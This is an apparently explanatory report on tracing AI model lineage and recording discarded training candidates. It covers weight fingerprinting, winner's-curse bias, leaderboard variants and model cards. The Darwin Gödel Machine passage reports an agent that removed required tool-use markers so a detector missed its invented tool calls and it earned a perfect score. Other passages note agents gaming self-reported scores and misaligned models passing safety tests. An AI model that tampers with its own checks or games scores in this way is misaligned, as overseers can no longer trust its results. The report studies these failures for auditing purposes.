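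Huawei denied the claim, the repository holding the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. The reported correlation of 0.927 also meant little without a baseline, because models with no common ancestor commonly score 0.3 to 0.7 on the same measure. Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool, modelDNA, partly so that the next dispute would not depend on a volunteer with the right skills and spare time.

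### Testing the weights

A statistical test of ancestry measures how unlikely the similarity between two models would be if they were unrelated. Large models begin training from random weights, so if two models started separately, their weights at matching positions should have almost no correlation. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a child's weights stay very close to its parent's.

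modelDNA needs the suspect model's weights and a database of possible ancestors. To save time, it reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model that may take up 15 GB. From each type of weight matrix in each layer it samples 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, always at the same positions, and compares the samples from two models:

```
similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (|a| |b|)
```

Here a and b are the two lists of sampled weights. For independent random lists of this length, the result would typically be within a few thousandths of zero. A quantized copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

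modelDNA combines this similarity with three other measurements: the layer-by-layer curves used in the Pangu case, some smaller sets of weights, and the matrices' singular values, which describe how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. A statistical model turns the four into a probability. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and inconclusive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90.

Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 real models with eight possible parents. The tool identified all 13 true pairs and made no false match among 107 unrelated ones. This is a good result, but the test was small. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, the tool's actual false-match rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, a scan against all 37 models in its database would produce about one false match on average, so the test cannot by itself support a public accusation.

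The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merged model. Because merging is roughly a weighted average, the merged model's sample is roughly the same average of its parents' samples:

```
y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + ... ,   where α₁ + α₂ + ... = 1
```

The tool finds the proportions α that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. It requires the candidate parents to be in the comparison. Adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little, which can make a model with one parent look like a merge, so the tool classifies a model as a merge only when the extra parents reduce the remaining error substantially.

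Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder or rotate its weights without changing what the model does. This defeats direct comparison of the weights but leaves their singular values intact. Adding or removing layers prevents layer-by-layer comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints previously thought robust. Even when nobody is hiding anything, a parent can be hard to identify among closely related models, since a model may match two versions of Mistral-7B equally well. These tests cannot detect distillation, because the student never had the teacher's weights.

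### Testing the outputs

A test based on outputs might detect such a student. The company VAIL feeds the same input tokens to each model and collects its logits, the raw scores the model gives to every possible next token. From these, VAIL estimates a simplified linear version of the model's calculation and lists the sizes of its eigenvalues. Comparing two models' lists gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The method does not inspect the weights, but it needs logits, which a chat service that returns only text does not provide.

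Chang and colleagues used this method alongside Cisco's own weight-based toolkit to study NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA's documentation shows that some Nemotron models descend from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own base models. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar in VAIL's, then counted how many were Qwen models.

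| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods recovered the documented order. In 100,000 random shuffles of the group labels, none gave an order this strong for the weights, and only one did for the outputs. NVIDIA had already disclosed these ancestors, but the study found that the connection remains detectable after further training and a change of publisher, which matters when nobody has disclosed it. Cisco warns that if someone later finds a backdoor in an upstream model, a company that lists its models only by publisher may miss the affected descendants.

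NVIDIA-built models are closer to Qwen than the catalogue average when compared by outputs, but not when compared by weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to produce synthetic training data, which may have made the outputs more similar. Chang and colleagues caution that differences between the two catalogues or methods could also explain why the results disagree.

These results describe whole groups, and the study gives no error rate for judging a single model. Results for individual models varied widely. At least one Nemotron model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours by outputs, while one built on NVIDIA's own weights had 38% Qwen models among its neighbours. Shared training data, tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) or training goals can make unrelated models look similar. The output test is therefore better suited to choosing which models to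 investigate than to settling a dispute.

### Comparing changes in knowledge with changes in weights

Shang, Li and colleagues (January 2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use weights and behaviour together. Their idea is that a parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning changed. To represent the change, they construct an artificial third model:

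```
θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C
```

θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the supposed parent and child, and θ₀ is the parent's weights before its own training. All three models then respond to the same test inputs. For image classifiers, these include pictures on the border between two categories. For language models, they are questions on several subjects, with five answers to each.

One neural network turns each model's responses into a vector h, and another, Φ, combines the vectors of the child and the artificial model. The test statistic is the similarity between this combination and the parent's vector:

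```
S = cos(h_P, Φ(h_C, h_Δ))
```

The two networks learn from pairs whose relationship is already known, so the method depends on some trustworthy lineage records to begin with.

In families of ResNet-18 image classifiers, scores clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. With a threshold of 0.7, an auditor could reject a false claim that a model's grandparent is its parent. A threshold of 0.3 separates related from unrelated models in these families with little overlap. The right threshold depends on the type of model. Among MobileNet-V2 classifiers, unrelated pairs scored below 0.1 and grandparents above 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 might miss some grandparents.

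The theoretical argument is weaker than these results. Shang and colleagues describe the match as a necessary condition of descent, which would let an auditor rule out a parent but not confirm one. Their proof goes further, but it assumes that the weight difference between unrelated models can't behave like the result of fine-tuning, which is close to what they need to prove.

Repeated fine-tuning lowers the score, since each generation loses more of the ancestor's knowledge. The method also needs θ₀, which the parent's owner or a trusted platform has to supply. It subtracts one model's weights from another's, so it does not work on a distilled student with a different architecture.

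### What these tests cannot recover

If the company lost its records and an auditor had only the weights of P and candidate 27, a similarity test could probably show that the two are related. It would not show which came first, because similarity is the same in both directions. Chang and colleagues took the direction of descent from NVIDIA's documents.

The match would not identify the training data either. A model trained on A and B and another trained on A alone could both match P closely. The auditor could not tell which rows the run used, or whether someone had filtered out the supplier's 12 private rows.

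The order in which models were merged can be impossible to recover from the final weights. If someone averages models P and Q equally, and then averages the result equally with model R, the final weights are one quarter P, one quarter Q and one half R. A single three-way merge in those proportions gives the same weights, apart from rounding, so no test on the weights could distinguish the two histories.

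The weights also don't show why the pipeline chose candidate 27. They would be the same whether it was picked for its test score, its low running cost or an engineer's preference. If the settings for run 27 did not depend on the other runs, its weights file would also be identical if the pipeline had never trained the other 39 candidates descended from P.

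## Keeping the record of discarded candidates

When a pipeline trains 40 models and keeps the one with the best test score, that score is usually too high, because the pipeline tends to pick a candidate that was lucky on the test. If the pipeline had trained only one model, its score would be about as likely to be too low as too high. The size of the error depends on how many candidates the pipeline tried and how much they differed, and the winner's own record doesn't include either of these.

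### Why the best of 40 scores is too high

The effect is easiest to see when all 40 candidates are equally good. Suppose each would correctly answer 80% of all the questions that customers might ask, and the pipeline tests them on 1,000 of those questions. A candidate that happens to do well on these particular questions scores above 80%. The standard deviation of this noise, s, is about 1.3 percentage points:

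```
s = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126
```

If each candidate's luck is independent of the others', the winner's expected score follows in four steps.

1. Each score equals 80% + s·z, where z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. The true value is the same for every candidate, so the one with the largest z wins.
3. A single z stays below 2.1 with probability 0.982. All 40 stay below it with probability 0.982⁴⁰, or about 0.48, so the winner's z exceeds 2.1 slightly more than half the time.
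4. The average of the largest z is 2.16. This is a little above the halfway point because the largest draw is occasionally much larger.

The best score therefore overstates the truth by about 2.2s, which is 2.7 percentage points here. The company would see a winner with 82.7% although no candidate is better than 80%. The factor grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Expected overstatement |
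|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 40 | 2.16s |
| 100 | 2.51s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that covers this case:

```
overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ + E[c]
```

σ is the spread of the measured gains, κ is the factor from the table, and h² is the share of the variance in those gains that reflects real differences. The last term, E[c], is the average of any error that all the candidates share. It is zero on fresh test questions. With 40 equally good candidates, h² is zero and the formula gives 2.16s again. If half the variance is real, the same spread of scores produces half the overstatement. An auditor needs the discarded candidates' scores to estimate σ, and repeated tests or a second test set to estimate h².

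Pipelines that keep a change only when the score improves add a further bias. If a change truly lowers accuracy by one point and the test's noise has a standard deviation of one point, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured effect is on average 1.53 points too high, so the pipeline logs a gain of roughly half a point instead of a one-point loss.

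### Candidates that share a test

The factor of 2.2 assumes independent luck, which is unrealistic for the example. All 40 candidates descend from P and answer the same 1,000 questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, every score rises together, and this shared luck doesn't help the pipeline choose one candidate over another. Only the part of the noise that differs between candidates inflates the winner's lead:

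```
overstatement = 2.16 · s · √(1 − ρ)
```

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between two candidates' noise. At ρ = 0.75, the overstatement halves to about 1.4 points in the example.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the effect in automated searches on 58 classification datasets, using the saved scores of every candidate. For each dataset, it took the first candidates the search tried and compared their best test score with that of the candidate that separate validation data would have picked. The average difference was 0.11 percentage points with two candidates, 0.13 with ten and 0.27 with 80. The calculation for independent noise gave differences about five times too large. If correlation alone explained that overestimate, ρ would be about 0.96.

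These errors are small for most purposes, but they matter when candidates differ by tenths of a point. They also come from searches over ordinary classifiers, and AI agents can produce larger ones because they adapt to earlier results. An agent that sees the scores of 26 candidates before it designs the next one can gradually fit its choices to the quirks of one test set, and the formulas above don't limit how far this can go. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) acknowledges that these errors can be large in principle and investigates why they tend to stay small in ordinary machine learning research.

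Some evidence suggests that agents lose performance this way. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. Agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when the experimenters chose the final submission by test score instead of validation score. This probably overstates the loss, since choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to repeated use of the same validation data. It adds that a lucky random seed can let a weak solution survive selection.

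### A fresh test and a correction

The simplest remedy is a holdout, a set of test questions that the pipeline doesn't use during the search. After choosing candidate 27, the company scores it on 1,000 new questions. Luck on the first test doesn't carry over, so if the candidate's true accuracy is 80%, the expected holdout score is 80%.

The company can use each holdout only once. If candidate 27 scores poorly and the company tries candidate 12 on the same questions, the holdout becomes another selection test and the chosen candidate's score is inflated again. The lineage record should include every use of the holdout, with the candidate, the time and the score, even when the company did not act on the result.

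The agent also must not be able to see the test scores. *ASIA* (Piga and Forgione, 2026) used an AI agent to search for models of physical systems such as a pair of water tanks and a small drone. The agent's instructions barred it from using test scores, but the program logged them during the search, and Piga and Forgione warn that the scores may have influenced the agent anyway. This is plausible, since *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that two AI research systems shifted their choices towards the candidates with the best test scores.

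If no fresh data exist, an auditor can correct for the number of trials by subtracting the expected overstatement from the score or by demanding stronger evidence. To keep the chance of a false improvement at 5%, a single candidate has to beat the baseline by about 1.6 standard deviations. With 40 candidates, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 40, which raises the threshold to about 3.0. This is stricter than necessary when the candidates are similar, because 40 near-copies have fewer chances of a lucky score than 40 independent models.

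Both corrections fail if the record is incomplete. If 35 of the 40 runs were missing, the auditor would use the factor for five candidates, subtract 1.5 points instead of 2.7, and count 1.2 points of luck as progress.

### Safety tests and repaired failures

Selection can also make a safety test more informative if the pipeline discards the candidates that fail. Suppose the pipeline draws 1,000 candidates and 10% are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. If 90% of the aligned candidates and 10% of the misaligned ones pass a safety test, then 90 of the 100 aligned candidates pass, as do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A new candidate that passes therefore has a 50% chance (90/180) of being aligned.

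The result changes if the pipeline adjusts each failed candidate until it passes, for example by adding a penalty to the training objective for failing the test. If a small change to a misaligned model's weights lets it pass without making it aligned, eventually all 1,000 candidates pass but only 100 are aligned. The probability that a passing model is aligned is then still the original 10%.

| Group | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
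|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed the first time | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Failed, then repaired until they passed | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Everything that finally passed | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The third row is the most useful for an auditor. The probability is 50% if the record shows that a candidate passed the first time, and about 1% if it shows that the candidate is a repaired failure. Both candidates may have the same test result, so the record has to include whether each one passed the first time or was repaired.

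Automated searches often fall between these cases. An agent might discard a failed candidate, read the test report and change the training data for the next attempt. It has then used the test to guide the search, even though it hasn't edited the failed weights. The record should include what the agent had read before it made each candidate.

The number of failures matters too, because nobody knows the true share of aligned candidates. Suppose an auditor considers shares of 10% and 1% equally likely. If the first candidate passes, the probability that it is aligned is about 34%. If 20 candidates fail and the next passes, that probability is only about 18%, because so many failures suggest that aligned candidates are rare. The auditor can't make this adjustment if the pipeline deleted the failures.

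Discarding failures helps very little when aligned candidates are rare or the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned and an aligned candidate is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the probability that a candidate is aligned to about 2%. Several independent tests would help more, but tests designed by the same people may miss the same problems. The calculation also assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently. If all 40 come from one parent model and one training method, they might all be aligned or all misaligned, and then drawing another would not help.

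Nor is training against a safety test always a mistake. After a pass, the odds that a model is aligned are the product of two numbers:

```
odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)
```

Training on the test usually makes misaligned models more likely to pass, since they learn how to. It may also increase the share of models that are aligned, especially early on, when a model's values are still forming and it can't yet pass by deception. If such training raised that share from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, a model that passed would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from discarding failures. Whether any real method has this effect is an open question.

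The ordinary training objective may already reward something close to the safety test, so whether a model was trained on the test can be a matter of degree. An auditor would want to know which tests, or near-copies of them, the pipeline used in training and at what stage. Failed candidates are also evidence about training methods. If one recipe fails nine times in ten and another half the time, dropping the first is a better use of the test than generating more candidates with both.

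### Searches that lose or keep their failures

A popular design for automated research keeps the sequence of successful changes and loses much of the rest. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) lets an AI agent improve the training code of a small language model. The agent edits one file, trains for five minutes, checks the validation score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night.

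Under the default instructions, the agent commits each change to git before testing it and resets the branch to the previous commit if the score doesn't improve. It keeps the table of results out of version control. The table has a line for each failure, but the code behind that line is no longer on any branch, and git may delete it after a few weeks. Someone who clones the repository gets the successful changes but can't tell how many attempts came between them. This is reasonable for a small demonstration, but other teams have built on the same loop.

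*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a loop that never resets the branch, so accepted changes, rejected changes and crashes all stay in the git history, each with its training script, list of input features and scores. *Scientist World* (2026) preserves each AI-run research attempt as a separate repository, with the agent's full activity and the log and score of every experiment. Attempts average 25 experiments and 35 commits.

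The discarded share can be large. In *Agora* (2026), many AI agents worked on one problem for almost 12 days and shared results through git. They submitted 1,124 scored results, of which 232 beat every earlier score. A history of improvements alone would have left out the other 79%. Agents began to label some results as negative only after the experimenters changed the display and some of the instructions partway through. An auditor would therefore need to compare scores to find the early failures, because a search by label would miss them.

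A pipeline can't rely on running the agent again to recreate its discarded candidates. As Piga and Forgione point out, the language model's choices vary between runs, so a second search may take a different path. The team can retrain the final model from its code, settings and seed, but it will have the discarded candidates only if the pipeline saved them during the first search. This would be less of a problem if the team ran the language model itself, with fixed settings and seeds.

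### The agent that removed its markers

A low-scoring candidate may be more trustworthy than the winner. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The language model inside each agent stays fixed, while its tools and working methods change. The system tests each new agent and adds it to an archive with a link to its parent. In later rounds, the system can branch from any archived agent, but it is more likely to choose those that perform better and have been explored less.

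In the main experiment, the share of software problems solved rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so a pipeline that deleted every such candidate would have lost part of that agent's ancestry.

Another experiment tried to stop agents from making up tool use. The underlying model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result as text without running anything. To detect this, the experimenters had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent's score was its average over three programming tasks, with a maximum of 2.

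Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers it was told to leave alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found no invented tool use even though the problem remained. Agent 96 scored 1.67 and had made an honest attempt to fix the problem, for example by deleting invented results from the output. Choosing by score alone would have released agent 114 and discarded agent 96.

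The archive showed the difference because it linked agent 114 to its parent and preserved the exact lines that changed, but someone still had to read them. The experimenters had hidden the checking code from the agents because they had found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. But the check relied on a log that the agents' own code produced. *Athanor* (2026), a system for automated model training, runs its evaluator outside the agent's reach, which stops the agent from editing it but doesn't help if the evaluator's evidence comes from the agent.

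The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is also incomplete. It keeps only agents that run and can still edit code, so counting its entries would understate the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues promise to release full logs as well, which might allow an auditor to count the discarded agents.

### Three searches with a complete log

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, paired a full record of candidates with a single holdout test. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapted autoresearch to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro area economic growth into one better forecast.

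The agent could edit one script. A separate program scored each version on data up to 2016, and a log recorded each version as kept or discarded by the agent, or as crashed. Shin also preserved every version as a git commit, so anyone could recompute a score instead of trusting the log. Three independent searches produced 661 experiments.

Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches ended, then scored the three winners on it. The table gives their errors relative to the error of a simple average of the forecasts, which is set to 1.

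| Search | Experiments | Error on search data | Error on holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three winners looked much better than the simple average during the search. On the holdout, two remained better, but run 3, which had cut the error by 19% on the search data, was 9% worse than the average. Its failure wasn't predictable from the search scores, because it had looked better than run 1.

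The holdout has only 36 quarters, and none of the improvements over the simple average is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some of the decline may also reflect changes in the economy, including the pandemic. Shin adds that the language model's training data might have included information about the later period, even though the holdout was absent from the agent's folder.

The log shows when each search drifted from its assigned method and in which direction, which the scores could not show. Shin had asked for a better way to tune one particular method and told the agent not to combine it with others, but the same instructions encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. All three searches began with the assigned method and drifted away from it as gains became harder to find. Run 2, the most successful, ended with a different approach based on ranking the forecasters.

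### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Outsiders face the same problem when a company publishes one score out of many. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several private variants of a model there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

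The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to see how much luck could affect its score. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the uncertainty ranges of the identical copies overlapped, that any company could test variants, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also called the variance in the critics' simulation arbitrary. Singh and colleagues' paper reports gains of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20 in that simulation, which are hard to reconcile.

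Both sides accept that choosing the best of several noisy scores creates some bias, but they disagree about how much. The identical copies allow a rough check. If their ranges of about 20 points either way are 95% ranges, they suggest a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 equally good variants would then gain about 20 points from luck. This is closer to Arena's estimate than to 100 points, but it was enough to move a model past several rivals. Arena is also right about new votes, since votes cast after the choice work like a holdout.

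Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once. Arena planned a smaller change. If a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, the published score would count as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. With a full list of variants and their scores, readers could work out the correction themselves.

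### Committing the plan before the results

A complete list of candidates doesn't show whether the pipeline fixed its selection rule in advance. Suppose the plan was to choose by accuracy, but candidate 27 came third on accuracy and first on politeness. Someone could switch the rule to politeness afterwards, and every number in the record would still be true. To prevent this, the pipeline can commit a plan before the first run. The plan should state how many candidates it will train, which tests and holdout it will use, how it will choose among the candidates and when it will stop.

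A date in git isn't strong evidence, because the person or program that makes a commit can set its date. For stronger evidence, the company can send the plan's digest to an outside party before training starts. That proves the plan existed by then, though it can't rule out that the company based the plan on an earlier, unrecorded search.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* shows how an early plan can help a reviewer. In one run, an agent tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help match wetlands with similar water patterns. Its plan included control tests with scrambled data and different random seeds, and a rule for deciding whether the result counted. The controls produced changes as large as the real data, yet the first draft's abstract reported the gain without applying the rule. A reviewing agent compared the draft with the plan, and the final paper said the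 study had not established an improvement. In another run, the draft's abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results.

The researcher who ran the project had also registered a plan to report every run. It called for five runs after a pilot. After seeing three of the results, the researcher decided to count the pilot as the first run and drop the last one. The paper discloses this as a departure from the plan. Plans often change for good reasons, and an auditor can judge the reason if the record contains both the original plan and the amendment.

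### What to record about a discarded candidate

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) uses a fixed form for every experiment in a search for robot navigation methods. Each experiment makes one kind of change to a named parent configuration, and an unalterable card holds the agent's prediction and the outcome. A similar form for the customer-service search might look like this, with invented values for candidate 14:

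| Field | Entry for candidate 14 | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 14 of 40, assigned before launch | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing run |
| Origin | Repair of candidate 9, which failed the privacy test | Separates new draws from repaired failures |
| Information used | Scores and test reports of candidates 1 to 13 | Shows how far earlier results guided the search |
| Change and prediction | Learning rate halved; 81% to 83% expected | Shows whether the explanation came before the result |
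| Inputs | Code commit; digests of P, A, B and the settings; random seed | Allows someone to repeat the run |
| Tests | Digests of test set and scoring script; every score, including repeats | Allows corrections for luck |
| Outcome | Finished | Distinguishes poor results from crashes and cancelled runs |
| Decision | Rejected by the accuracy rule; decided by the selection script | Reveals exceptions to the plan |
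| Weights | SHA-256 digest; deleted on 3 March | Identifies the file if a copy turns up |

The "Origin" field needs at least three values: a new draw, a change to an earlier candidate, and a repair made in response to a failed safety test. The record should keep the decision separate from the scores, because the decision may be only an opinion. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, for instance, the agent itself classifies each attempt as accepted or discarded. The pipeline should write the first entries before training begins, so that a crash leaves an unfinished record instead of none. It should store them where the agent can add entries but not alter old ones.

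### When the weights cost too much to keep

Weights take up most of the storage. If each candidate has eight billion weights at two bytes each, its file takes up 16 GB and all 40 take up 640 GB. A search with 1,586 evaluations, the number in AutoLR's logs, would need about 25 TB at that size, before counting checkpoints. If the runs train LoRA adapters, the pipeline can store one copy of P and a much smaller file for each candidate.

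Otherwise it can compute each file's digest, delete the file and keep what is needed to regenerate it. The loop in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* does nearly this. Each run overwrites the fitted model, a small statistical one, but anyone can regenerate it byte for byte by checking out the old commit and rerunning the script. A retrained neural network may not match its old digest because of hardware effects, but retraining could still show whether the recorded score was plausible.

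Each candidate's test answers are worth keeping in full. A thousand short answers take up a few megabytes, so 40 sets need very little storage compared with the weights. An auditor can use the answers to rescore every candidate if someone finds a mistake in the test, and to estimate the correlation ρ instead of guessing it. *Winning by Peeking* suggests that a wrong guess could change the correction fivefold.

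Saved answers don't help with a question that nobody asked at the time. If the company later discovers that candidate 27 leaks private information, it may want to know whether the rejected candidates did too, and it can only find out if it kept their weights. A sensible compromise is to keep the weights of the closest runners-up, every candidate that failed a safety test, and every candidate that later ones were built from. The company could also keep a random sample of the rest, drawn by a program that the agent doesn't control.

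## Model cards, bills of materials and legal disclosure

People outside the example company will rarely see its lineage graph. Customers, regulators and businesses that want to buy the model usually get a summary document instead. Each kind of summary suits different readers and leaves out different parts of the graph, but nearly all kinds can omit the 39 rejected candidates.

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

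Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document, published with a trained model, that describes what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. The proposal has nine sections. For the released model in the example, a card with invented values might look like this:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1.0, released 6 March; fine-tuned from P; licence and contact address |
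| Intended use | Questions about orders and refunds; unsuitable for legal advice |
| Factors | Language of the question |
| Metrics | Share of answers that the scoring script marks correct |
| Evaluation data | 1,000 questions that the search did not use |
| Training data | Past conversations (A) and a supplier's sample answers (B) |
| Quantitative analyses | 80% overall; 84% on 750 English questions, 68% on 250 Spanish ones |
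| Ethical considerations | The conversations contain customers' personal details |
| Caveats and recommendations | The pipeline chose this model from 40 candidates |

The company chooses whether to include the last entry, the number of candidates. None of the model card's nine sections is specifically for that number, so a card without it would still look complete.

Datasets have their own document, the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Its questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A good datasheet for B would show whether people or a language model wrote the sample answers, which matters because of subliminal learning.

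A system card describes the whole product around a model, including filters, standing instructions and connected tools. In the example, it would add that the assistant can look up orders and that a filter removes bank details from its replies. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for the long safety reports they publish with new models. These reports typically give far more space to safety tests than to training data sources.

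According to the Shorenstein Center's *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (2024), documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust, and the people who write it have to make trade-offs. A list of all 40 settings files, for example, would help an auditor but be useless to most customers. Model cards are hard to compare because publishers choose their own headings, and the same information about a model's use may appear under any of dozens of names.

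### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so users can quickly check whether they depend on a faulty one. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. It is a structured file that software can search, whereas a model card is mostly prose.

The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. CycloneDX added machine learning models in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 (2024). SPDX describes a model and its datasets as separate packages and connects them with named relationships:

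```
candidate27   descendantOf   parentP
candidate27   trainedOn      datasetA, datasetB
candidate27   testedOn       holdoutSet
```

CycloneDX puts a model card inside the bill of materials. A shortened entry for the released model would be:

```
"type": "machine-learning-model",
"name": "customer-answers",
"version": "1.0",
"hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c83f..."}],
"pedigree": {"ancestors": [{
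    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "P"}]},
"modelCard": {
  "modelParameters": {
    "task": "question answering",
    "datasets": [{"ref": "dataset-A"}, {"ref": "dataset-B"}]},
  "quantitativeAnalysis": {"performanceMetrics": [{
    "type": "accuracy",
    "value": "0.80",
    "slice": "1,000 holdout questions",
    "confidenceInterval": {
      "lowerBound": "0.775",
      "upperBound": "0.825"}}]}}
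```

The two dataset references point to entries elsewhere in the file, which can give each dataset's digest, source and licence.

The table shows where each document has a place for the main parts of the lineage record.

| Part of the record | Model card | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Text under model details | *descendantOf* relationship | Pedigree |
| Training data | Text | *trainedOn* relationship | Dataset references |
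| Settings | Text, if included | Hyperparameter field | General properties |
| Scores | Quantitative analyses | Metric field | Performance metrics |
| Other personal or safety risks | Ethical considerations | Risk assessment and sensitive-data fields | Considerations |
| Rejected candidates | No dedicated section | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

SPDX has a free-text field for information about training, and CycloneDX has an optional part, called a formulation, that can describe the workflow that made a component. A company could record the search in either. However, two companies would probably do so in different ways, and a program could not easily compare their records.

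Bills of materials are most useful for tracing a known problem. If a supplier withdraws a dataset, a business that uses hundreds of models can search their bills of materials for the dataset's identifier, without access to anyone's lineage graph. This only finds the models whose makers listed the dataset, and a signature on the file doesn't guarantee that they did.

### How much publishers fill in

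Liang and colleagues (2024) examined Hugging Face model cards in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. About 74% of the cards covered training, but only 17% covered limitations, 15% evaluation and 2% environmental impact. A section about training doesn't necessarily identify the data, and the tags of most models on the site list neither a training dataset nor a parent model.

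Large companies publish longer documents, but these have serious gaps too. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies' disclosures on 100 indicators.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 |

In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies most often left out information about training data, the computing power used in training, and how people used the model after release. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. The indicators and the group of companies had changed, so the drop in the average doesn't measure the decline in openness precisely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that leading labs are disclosing less, and adds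 that independent tests don't always confirm the results developers report.

Transparency ratings depend heavily on the choice of indicators. In January 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation rated seven models on 21 measures, which covered user documentation as well as technical details. Meta's Llama 3.2 came first with 88.9 points out of 100 and xAI's Grok-2 came last, according to MacKenzie's *New Research Ranks AI Models by Transparency*. These scores are based on what companies have published, so an auditor cannot use them to tell whether the disclosures are true.

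### Cards written by the pipeline

A pipeline that releases models without human supervision can also write their model cards. For example, Hugging Face's training library drafts a card from the settings and scores of a training run. If the script doesn't name the dataset, the draft describes the model as fine-tuned on "an unknown dataset". Under headings such as intended use, the library inserts the placeholder "More information needed".

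Readers can see the gaps in an incomplete model card. Language models can fill those gaps with fluent text, which makes cards more complete but errors harder to find. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), Liu and colleagues built a system that retrieves passages from a model's paper and code repository and writes a card from them. They reported gains in completeness, objectivity and faithfulness to the sources. But a faithful card can still be wrong or incomplete if its sources are.

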